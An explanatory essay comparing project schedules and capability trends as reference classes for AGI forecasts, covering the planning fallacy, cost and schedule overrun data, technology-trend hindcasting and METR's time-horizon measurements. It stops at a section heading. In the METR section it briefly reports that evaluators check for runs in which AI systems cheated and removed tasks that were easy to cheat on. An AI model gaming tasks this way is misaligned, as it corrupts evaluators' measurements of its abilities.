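# Project schedules versus capability trends as reference classes for AGI forecasts

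## What is a reference class, and which two are in dispute for AGI forecasts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work. Many forecasters date it in one of two ways. Some work from a plan, listing the steps to a defined product, estimating how long each will take and adding up the durations. Others work from a trend, taking measurements of the best AI systems over several years and extending the line until it reaches a level they are willing to call AGI. Planned projects usually finish late, and people who know this often conclude that any AGI forecast should be later, whichever method produced it. Whether they are right depends on which past cases make a fair comparison. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class.

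### One event, several classes

A reference class is the set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict a new one. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains the idea with the example of a publisher estimating the sales of a new book. The publisher could look at other books by the same author, on the same topic, or of the same general type, such as hardcover novels.

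These classes can give very different answers. Suppose all three of the author's earlier novels sold more than 15,000 copies, as did 20 percent of novels on the topic and 2 percent of hardcover novels. The estimated chance that the new book passes 15,000 is then close to 100 percent, 20 percent, or 2 percent, depending on the class. All three figures are correct for past books, and the new book belongs to all three classes.

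Kahneman and Tversky described the choice of reference class as a trade-off. The broadest class has the most data, but its books may be too varied to help the publisher much in predicting this one's sales. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any before it. They thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise, but that is a judgment about books and doesn't follow from any rule.

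The probability of an event can change with how one classifies the event, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Many treat it as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of cases in some series that turn out a certain way. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that rival accounts of probability have their own versions of the problem, including subjectivism, the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a forecaster can't avoid the problem by saying that a 30 percent chance of AGI by some date is only a personal estimate.

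*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper in the philosophy of science, argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, as an insurer does. It concedes that those tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case. The arrival of AGI is an individual case, so the tools cannot settle which reference class to use for it.

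### Inside view and outside view

A forecaster taking the inside view reasons from the details of the case itself, while one taking the outside view starts from how similar cases turned out.

The standard illustration comes from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993). In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how many months the team still needed to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams at the same stage and how much longer they had taken. The expert said that about 40 percent of them had never finished, and that he could think of none among the rest that took less than seven years or more than ten. He also couldn't name anything that gave Kahneman's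 team an advantage. The project ended about eight years later.

The story is useful because the expert already knew the relevant history when he joined everyone else in the first round of guesses. He didn't use it until somebody asked a different question.

Kahneman and Tversky had already named this error the planning fallacy in 1977. People underestimate how long their own project will take even when they know that similar projects ran late. As a remedy, they suggested asking how long such projects usually take, then choosing a prediction between that average and the estimate based on the project's details. The less predictable the outcome, the closer the prediction should be to the average. They said that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically.

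They also noticed that some problems have hardly any past cases to consult, such as predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. Predicting when AGI will arrive looks like another such problem.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

Comparing dates for AGI requires knowing what event each date refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions in current use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some expert surveys instead use machines that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. A stricter standard requires AI to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world as much as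 the Industrial Revolution did, with no separate test of ability.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure AGI with a score. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides human cognition into ten domains such as reasoning and memory, and adapts psychological tests for each. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory storage an especially weak area.

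The definition of AGI can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labor only by 2116. Some of the gap arises because the later date covers economic deployment as well as ability, but the wording of the questions seems to matter too.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition or a test. Astra had scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7 percent in the standard setup.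 The benchmark's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, another researcher he interviewed, objected that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, says that the field has no clear framework for measuring this progress, and proposes one. A forecast therefore needs a threshold, meaning a level on some scale that the forecaster agrees to treat as the arrival of AGI, because otherwise two people could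 agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

### Two forecasts for June 2029

Here are two invented forecasts, both made in December 2026.

A team at an AI company plans to build an automated researcher, which it will call AGI. It lists five steps: build a larger computing cluster (8 months), train a new model on it (6 months), teach the model to carry out long projects with software tools (7 months), test it for safety (4 months) and prepare it for release (5 months). The team does the steps one after another, so the total is

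8 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 5 = 30 months,

and the date is June 2029. This is a project schedule.

An analyst elsewhere has no plan to build anything. She uses a measure called the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, here 50 percent. The evaluation organization METR fits a curve to the time horizons of successive AI models. For models from 2023 onward, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 131 days. Suppose that the best system today manages tasks of 16 hours, and that the analyst will call it AGI when a system manages tasks of 2,048 hours, about a working year. Both numbers are made up for the example, and whether such a system would deserve the name is a separate judgment. The time that remains is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

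131 days × log₂(2,048 ÷ 16) = 131 × 7 = 917 days.

That is 30 months, and the date is again June 2029. This is a capability trend.

The dates agree, but they are based on different information. The team's forecast concerns one product from one company, and it depends on every step in the list. If the cluster is three months late and nobody can make up the time, the product will be three months late too. The analyst's forecast depends on the best result in the field continuing to double at the same pace. She doesn't say which company will reach 2,048 hours or how, and she could make the forecast without reading any company's plans.

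Suppose a reviewer knows that projects like the team's have typically taken one and a half times as long as planned. The team should probably extend its schedule from 30 months to 45, which moves the date to September 2030. A schedule correction is extra time that a forecaster adds because similar projects ran late.

One could argue that the analyst should also move her date to September 2030, because companies have to build AGI, companies work in projects, and projects run late. Forecasters have reasoned this way about real dates. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a written debate with Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo conceded that he had fallen for the planning fallacy about AI companies and put the error at a few years.

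The analyst has no list of steps for the correction to stretch. If she keeps the starting point and the threshold, she can turn her 30 months into 45 only by assuming that time horizons will double about every 196 days instead of every 131. METR gets almost exactly that figure, 196.5 days, when it fits the curve to its whole series instead of only the models since 2023. A critic could therefore argue for September 2030 by saying that the recent pace won't last. The critic would be arguing from measurements of AI and wouldn't need to know anything about late projects.

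### Why "outside view" does not settle it

The analyst can say she has already taken the outside view, because she ignored the companies' plans and looked only at what AI systems had done in the past. So even if the outside view beats the inside view, it doesn't follow that everyone should add the extra time.

Kokotajlo had complained about this looseness two years before the debate, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He listed the things he had heard people call an outside view, including reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, deference to expert surveys, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. His list for the inside view also included trend extrapolation, in cases where the forecaster gives a reason for extending one particular trend. Cotra's model of AGI dates was on both lists. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference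 entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, records more senses, such as the contrast between thinking a question through alone and taking account of what other people believe.

The analyst's forecast looks like an outside view compared with the team's list of steps. But it looks like an inside view compared with a forecast that extends the growth of the world economy, because she then has to explain why time horizons are the better guide to AGI.

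Kokotajlo worried that calling other methods an "outside view" gives them the good reputation that reference class forecasting has earned. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of the term he came across involved a reference class. In one of his examples, which is very close to the present dispute, a speaker doubles an AGI estimate because they feel that things generally take longer than people expect, and admits that some data would be better. Kokotajlo wanted the speaker to call this a bias correction, so that a listener would know to ask where the factor of two came from. He did not object to the correction itself.

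There are no past AGIs whose development times a forecaster could use. Kahneman and Tversky suggested a way around this kind of gap. They observed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, but much easier to compare by the percentage by which they went over budget. A forecaster can treat dates in a similar way, by checking how far earlier forecasts of the same type missed and in which direction.

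The team's reference class is past project schedules, measured by how far they overran, while the analyst's is past extrapolations of technology trends, measured by how far they differed from what happened. Kokotajlo mentions that the researcher Tom Davidson used four other classes for transformative AI. One could also use past predictions of AGI itself, which have tended to put it 15 to 25 years away whenever they were made, according to research that Sarma and colleagues cite, though the dataset is small. But the argument over late projects is about schedules and trends. The team can use the average overrun to decide how much time to add, but it is useful to the analyst only if developments forecast from trends also tend to arrive late, and for similar reasons.

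## How late do planned projects finish, and why?

The correction that moved the AI team's date from June 2029 to September 2030 used an invented overrun. Researchers have measured real overruns, but they have far more data on cost than on time. The typical overrun varies a lot by kind of project and is close to zero for some kinds.

### Why plans come out too short

In a 1979 volume on forecasting, Kahneman and Tversky traced the planning fallacy to people's habit of taking the inside view. Wishful thinking explains some of the errors, but they noted that people often underestimate even when they face a penalty for it.

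Part of their explanation is arithmetic. A building will be finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike, the weather holds, and so on. Suppose that ten things could go wrong, independently of each other, and that each has a 5 percent chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so a planner who correctly thinks each problem unlikely still faces a 40 percent chance of at least one. People have poor intuitions about this. They may add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky thought they usually add too little, because the new figure stays close to the one they started from.

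Douglas Hofstadter made a joke of the same complaint in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter's law, which programmers like to quote, is that a task always takes longer than you expect, even if you allow for Hofstadter's law. If it were literally true, no correction could be large enough, but records of finished projects show that some finish early and that most overruns are limited.

### Students and their theses

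Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 psychology students who were completing their honors theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Each student predicted by telephone when they would submit the thesis, and also gave dates for if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in.

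The students' average best guess was 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average, 64 percent longer. That is also longer than their average worst-case estimate of 48.6 days, though with so few students that gap could be chance. Fewer than a third of the students met their best guess. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later.

Students who predicted a later date tended to submit later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. This is a reason to move a planner's estimate later instead of discarding it.

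In a second study, Buehler and colleagues asked students to predict when they would finish tasks they meant to complete within a week. School assignments took an average of 10.7 days against a predicted 5.8, and other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 days against 5.0. Telling some students that the researchers would check their predictions made no difference, which suggests that the students weren't just trying to look good. They had felt 74 percent certain of finishing their school assignments by the predicted time, but only 37 percent did. Most of those with a deadline still met it. They had expected to finish a week early and finished about two days early.

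In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues tested a remedy. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks, and the computer logged when each student finished. Students who only made a prediction were too optimistic, as were students who first recalled how close to their deadlines they usually finished. A third group also worked out what date their usual habits implied and described how the tutorial might take that long. This group's predictions were right on average, at 7.0 days.

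But their individual predictions were no more accurate than anyone else's. They missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days for the students who got no help, because the predictions were now too late about as often as too early. Removing the bias from a set of forecasts may not make each one any less uncertain.

### Railways, roads and software

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, points out that most of these experiments used students doing simple tasks. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), he leaves open how far the results apply to people planning a subway line.

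Flyvbjerg's own data on finished projects, reported in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), show that after adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost an average of 44.7 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. The forecasts did not improve over the 70 years the data cover. If the problem were poor data or crude models, one would expect some improvement, and errors in both directions would roughly cancel out.

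Software projects show a different pattern. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 information technology projects from companies and US government agencies, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median project came in on budget, and overruns were about as common as underruns. A minority of very bad projects pulled the average up. Some 495 projects, or about 11 percent, cost more than twice their estimate. In the most extreme case, a project budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

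The large overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found the same pattern in the schedules of 962 projects. Their fitted curve starts at 1.08 times the planned duration. Among projects at least that late, the share that took more than *x* times as long as planned is

(*x* ÷ 1.08)^−2.3.

This gives a project that has slipped noticeably a chance of about 24 percent of taking more than twice as long as planned (*x* = 2), and about 10 percent of taking more than three times as long (*x* = 3). The tail for cost is even heavier.

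The researchers simulated projects with 300 components each to see what could produce such a tail. About half of the components had no links to others, while one had links to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one randomly chosen component went over budget, and the overrun spread to the components that depended on it. It usually spread little but occasionally reached a large part of the project. The simulated overruns also followed a power law, which shows that dependence between components could produce the pattern, although the researchers built the uneven links into the model.

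The figures from real projects may somewhat understate overruns. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share data, and those firms may manage their projects better than most. The sample also leaves out canceled projects, which is a large omission if companies abandon projects as often as the curriculum teams in Kahneman's story did.

### Reference class forecasting, step by step

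Flyvbjerg turned the idea of consulting past cases into a procedure that he calls reference class forecasting. In 2003 the British Treasury warned that people who appraise public projects are systematically too optimistic, and recommended adjustments based on past projects. Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm Cowi calculated such adjustments for the Department for Transport, which began requiring them in 2004.

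The forecaster starts by choosing a set of finished projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough for a fair comparison. Flyvbjerg used 172 projects for roads. This category also covered cycle paths and bus lanes, because the comparison depends on similar overrun risk rather than physical resemblance.

Next, the forecaster calculates each project's percentage overrun and ranks the results. Of the roads, 40 percent overran by 10 percent or less, and 80 percent by 32 percent or less.

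Finally, the forecaster decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and reads off the matching correction. For a road with an estimated cost of £100 million, someone who accepts a 50 percent risk should budget £115 million, and someone who accepts only a 20 percent risk should budget £132 million. The corrections for other projects are larger:

| Type of project | Added cost for a 50% risk of overrun | Added cost for a 20% risk of overrun |
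|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

A government that funds many projects can use the middle column, since savings on one project can pay for overruns on another, but someone with a single project and no spare money needs the right-hand column.

The procedure works the same way for time. Suppose the reviewer of the AI team's 30-month plan finds ten finished projects of a similar kind. Dividing the time each one took by the time its team had planned gives these invented ratios:

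0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6, 4.0.

Five of the ten took no more than 1.5 times the planned duration. If the team accepts a 50 percent risk of being late, it should allow

30 × 1.5 = 45 months,

which gives September 2030. Eight of the ten took no more than twice as long as planned, so for a 20 percent risk the team should allow

30 × 2.0 = 60 months,

which gives December 2031. The average ratio is 1.78, which would mean about 53 months, but that figure owes a lot to the one project that took four times as long as planned. With only ten cases, the reviewer can say very little about a 5 percent risk.

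In October 2004, the engineering firm Ove Arup made an early practical use of the method when it reviewed the plans for a second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter estimated a base cost of £255 million and had already added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Using the rail figures, Arup calculated that the project needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. By this measure, the promoter's allowance for optimism was too small, much as Kahneman and Tversky would have expected.

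Past overruns already include the effects of strikes, bad ground and problems that nobody had thought of, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess what will go wrong. Flyvbjerg would let managers use a smaller correction only if they can show that they estimate better than the people who ran the earlier projects.

### Where the lateness comes from

Several quite different things can make a project late, and the same overrun can result from any of them.

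Planners tend to picture the work going smoothly. Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 percent of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3 percent were about possible problems, and 1 percent were about past problems. The students could remember missing earlier predictions, but they blamed passing circumstances for their own lateness more often than for their friends' lateness. The study did not find that students who thought about the past made better predictions, so it is better evidence of how people plan than of what makes them late.

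Planners also leave tasks out of their estimates. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a study in which 35 software companies bid on the same project. The 17 companies that first took part in a preliminary study bid about 70 percent more than the others. Companies that had done similar projects bid about 60 percent more than those that hadn't, probably because they had seen more of the tasks involved and included them in their bids.

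Projects can run late even when nobody is biased. Suppose that three painters would each need 100 hours to paint a house, and that they estimate 80, 100 and 120 hours. Their estimates are right on average, but if the owner hires the painter with the lowest estimate, the job runs 25 percent over. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more bidders and more uncertainty. It also affects which projects people start, since a plan that looks quick is more likely to get approval. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen calculated that a software company competing with several others might need to add about 15 percent to its estimate to compensate. A low bid can still be accurate, though. In one trial, they hired seven companies to build the same system. The lowest bidder had estimated only 18 percent of the median time, and it finished on schedule with good work.

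Some planners also lie. A consultant told Flyvbjerg that he had asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg argued in 2003 that Kahneman and his coauthor Dan Lovallo had underrated such deception. He and Kahneman later agreed that both honest optimism and deception play a part, and that deception matters more as the money and the political pressure grow.

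It is hard to say how much deception contributes to overruns. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen think the claim that it is the main cause is poorly documented, at least for predictions of time. They cite a survey in which 66 percent of IT professionals admitted having lied about cost or time predictions, but also a study that found such distortions rare. Their most suggestive example is a report on 31 large road projects in Norway. The average overrun was zero relative to the budgets set when work began, but 53 percent relative to the earlier figures that parliament saw when it decided whether to build. Either lying or honest omissions from the early estimates would produce that pattern.

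The cause affects the remedy. A planner who is honestly too optimistic may welcome data on past projects. One who deliberately understates the cost probably knows the data already, and will change the estimate only if someone else checks it or penalizes understatement. An independent reviewer can apply the same correction in both cases, because it depends only on how earlier projects turned out.

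### When people overestimate

The planning fallacy is less general than commonly believed. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed the research on how people predict working time and found no overall tendency toward optimism. Predictions were off by around 20 to 30 percent on average, but they were too high about as often as too low.

Size seems to explain much of the difference. People tend to overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones. Most of the software estimates in the review were for small tasks, and the median estimate was unbiased or even too high. Among software projects of at least 100 working hours, the median overrun was about 20 percent, much less than stories about software disasters would suggest.

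Familiarity can also affect estimates. When researchers asked pianists to predict how long they would take to play pieces they knew, the pianists overestimated by 48 percent for recently learned pieces and underestimated by 19 percent for pieces they knew extremely well. Incentives can push estimates upward. Restaurant staff tend to exaggerate how long customers will wait for a table, because customers get angry when they wait longer than promised.

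Who is predicting also matters. In Buehler and colleagues' last experiment, observers who predicted when somebody else would finish a task guessed too late. They made more use of the other person's past record than people make of their own when predicting for themselves. So forecasts of completion times are not always too early, even for the same task.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest two reasons why so many projects still seem to finish late. People start projects that have optimistic estimates and drop many that have pessimistic ones, so they rarely find out when a pessimistic estimate was wrong. Tasks can also run over their estimates by more than they can come in under them. A task expected to take two hours can take eight, but it can't finish more than two hours early.

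### What the correction needs

A plan can be adjusted for overruns only if it has a stated duration and a known starting point. The adjustment also depends on when the plan was made. The British corrections apply to estimates made at the decision to build. The Edinburgh tram line had not yet reached that stage, so Arup warned that even its higher figures were probably too low. The difference can be large. On the Norwegian roads, the average overrun was either zero or 53 percent, depending on which estimate it was measured from.

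Comparing planned and actual finish dates is a fair test of an estimate only if the product stays the same. Planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963. A scaled-down version opened in 1973, so the ten-year delay understates how far off the original plan was. On smaller projects, teams sometimes meet a date by cutting features or quality. If a company can decide near the end what counts as finished, its record of finishing on time is weak evidence of how well it estimates.

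Finally, there have to be comparable projects that have already finished. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about one's own, but only for someone doing "something broadly similar" to earlier work. Planners are often too quick to say that nothing similar exists. According to Flyvbjerg, NASA's leaders rejected the idea that the Apollo program was unique, arguing that the basic technology already existed. They also raised their engineers' estimate from $13 billion to $20 billion and delivered the program on budget. They chose the increase by judgment, without a table of past overruns, and one success can't show that the method is reliable.

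Flyvbjerg accepts that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technology. The hypothetical AI team might still build one for parts of its plan from earlier computing clusters, training runs and product releases. For each of these projects, the reviewer would need the actual completion date and the date its own team originally predicted.

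## How accurate are extrapolated technology trends?

Trend forecasts are easier to check than project schedules, because checking a schedule requires a record of what the planners predicted. For a trend, a researcher can take a long series of past measurements, hide the later years, extrapolate from the earlier ones and measure the error. Forecasters call this hindcasting. Two large hindcasting studies found that errors grow quickly as forecasts reach further ahead. One also checked whether the errors tended in one direction, and found no clear bias for roughly the first decade.

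### Counting doublings

The invented analyst's calculation works for any quantity that doubles at a steady pace:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level).

An error in the current level shifts the forecast by a fixed amount. If the true level is half the measured one, the forecast needs one more doubling, which adds 131 days to the analyst's 917 however far away her threshold is. An error in the doubling time can shift the forecast more, because it changes the length of every doubling.

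The formula gives a single date. To say how wrong that date might be, a forecaster also needs a model of how trends wander.

### How errors build up

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock *n*:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + *n*.

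Someone who fits a straight line through all the data expects the cost to return to that line after a bad year. In a random walk, the cost continues from wherever the bad year left it. Farmer and Lafond therefore start each forecast from the latest measurement and add the average yearly change. On average, this gave better forecasts than the fitted line, especially over short horizons.

In this model the error has two sources, and the expected squared error is

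K² × (τ + τ²/*m*),

where τ is the number of years ahead, K is the size of a typical yearly shock, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks piling up. The second comes from not knowing the drift exactly, since a small mistake in the yearly rate repeats every year. The two terms are equal when a forecaster looks as far ahead as the data reach back.

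Solar panels make a good example. Their price fell by about 10 percent a year, with K at 0.15 and 33 yearly changes to learn from. Ten years ahead, the typical error in the logarithm is

0.15 × √(10 + 100/33) ≈ 0.54,

so the price could easily be off by a factor of e^0.54, or about 1.7. With only five yearly changes to learn from, the factor would be about 2.3.

Real errors were larger than this simple version predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model matched the errors well. For solar panels, this adjustment raises the predicted typical ten-year error to a factor of about 2.1.

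Solar panel prices fall by about 10 percent a year, so they take about seven years to halve. A ten-year forecast with the typical price error of a factor of two is therefore off by about seven years in timing. The same price error corresponds to much less time in a technology that improves faster. But Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies have larger yearly shocks, so the gain in predictability of their dates is smaller than their speed would suggest.

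### Hindcasts of dozens of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each point in the past, they used the earlier data to forecast the years that followed, using several rival formulas. Their error model implies that a typical forecast missed by about 10 percent after one year, by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of about 3 after twenty. These are averages across very different products, and they measure only the size of the errors, so they don't show whether progress tended to come earlier or later than forecast.

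Farmer and Lafond kept track of whether forecasts were too high or too low. They used 53 technologies, most of them from the same database, and estimated each trend from only five yearly changes to make as many forecasts as possible. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, they could not reject the hypothesis that the errors had no bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though far fewer series were long enough to test this.

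Trend forecasts are an alternative to expert opinion, which can suffer from herding or vested interests. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

Nagy and colleagues also tested whether costs are better predicted from time or from cumulative production. Under Moore's law, in the general form they use, cost falls by a steady percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law did slightly better, but the two were hard to tell apart because production of nearly everything in the database also grew exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found Wright's law only slightly more accurate too, and found that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same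 direction.

So past data give little help in deciding whether progress depends on the passage of time or on effort. If effort is about to change, a forecaster needs to know which. Nagy and colleagues point out that if solar panel production suddenly began to grow faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in prices, but Moore's law would not.

### Solar power and aircraft speed

Solar power is the best-known case of official forecasts underestimating a technology's growth. Through the 2000s and 2010s, scenarios from the International Energy Agency repeatedly showed yearly installations leveling off, but installations kept growing. One of the agency's more optimistic scenarios had solar panels supplying 16 percent of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond compared it with a simple extension of solar's past growth, in which solar would reach 20 percent of all energy use by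 2027.

Solar's share of electricity rose from about 1 percent in 2015 to about 7 percent in 2024, so the agency's figure for 2050 now looks far too low. But solar cannot reach 20 percent of all energy by 2027, so the trend line rose much too fast. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend.

Solar panel prices fell faster than the trend predicted. Extending the 10 percent yearly decline from 82 cents per watt in 2013 gives about 27 cents in 2024, when Chinese factories were selling panels for around 10 cents. That is a large miss, though the actual price is within the 95 percent range implied by the model. The other trend forecast for this industry erred in the opposite direction, predicting change too early.

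Aircraft speed is a trend that stopped. The official speed record rose from about 606 miles per hour in late 1945 to about 2,070 in 1965, doubling roughly every 11 years. A forecaster who extended that line would have expected a record of about 4,100 miles per hour in 1976. A Lockheed SR-71 set a record of 2,193 that year, and no jet has officially beaten it since, so the forecast would have failed even with 50% more time. Higher speeds were physically possible, since an experimental rocket plane, the X-15, had flown at more than 4,500 miles per hour in 1967. But heat and fuel use made such speeds expensive, and few people had a reason to pay for them.

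### The trends that nobody collected

Neither hindcasting study includes aircraft speed, because both track costs. They may also leave out many promising trends that did not last.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They chose these using each technology's full data series, including years they treated as unknown in their hindcasts. A forecaster in the past would not have had the later data, and might have extended some of those trends before they flattened or reversed.

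The database may be selective too. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures in the same unit, so a product that failed after five years would be excluded. They note that production rarely fell much for any technology in their data. Farmer and Lafond showed that removing half the technologies at random did not change how errors grew, but this test can't correct for technologies that were never in the data.

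The missing cases are mostly ones where progress fell short of the extrapolated trend. Including them would probably make trend forecasts look less reliable and more prone to dates that are too early, though it is hard to say by how much. A careful forecaster would have extended only well-established trends, which are less likely to have failed, although aircraft speed had been rising for 60 years before its trend failed.

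### How METR measures the time horizon

To measure time horizons, METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose outcomes a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

The AI system then attempts each task several times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this takes at least one to two weeks per system. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

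1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The number β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, but its curve was so shallow that its 80 percent horizon was only about 70 minutes.

The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long AI systems spend on them. AI systems usually finish them several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% averaged across two-hour tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

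METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend. It also tried linear and hyperbolic growth on the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. A forecaster choosing a threshold also has to consider how well these horizons represent ordinary work.

### Seven months and four months

METR's first results, from March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since METR released a revised version in January 2026, people often quote a doubling time of a little over four months, but the two figures cover different periods. The doubling time for the whole series stayed at about 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. The shorter figure covers only models since 2023. METR had already estimated 165 days for those models with the old tasks, and the new tasks lowered the estimate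 to 131 days, or 4.3 months.

The revision expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also fixed or removed tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on, then retested 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so some of the change reflects the choice of tasks rather than how fast AI improved.

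The trend is faster when measured from a later starting year. For models since 2024, the doubling time is 89 days. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates the recent pace at about 10 times per year, compared with roughly 3 times before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power.

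Some independent evidence suggests that progress did speed up. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores rose nearly twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. The index rises in roughly straight lines, so a forecaster would estimate the time to reach a given score by dividing the remaining points by the points gained per year, instead of counting doublings.

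Part of the apparent speed-up could still come from using task length as the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how much harder tasks get for AI systems as they get longer for humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's horizons for GPT-4 are between 3 and 4 minutes, so a trend that starts in 2023 begins in this easier range.

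But that can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, which is already past the easy stretch. The horizon then doubled 3.6 times in just under a year, or once every 3.2 months, to reach 12 hours with Opus 4.6.

### From 12 hours to a working month

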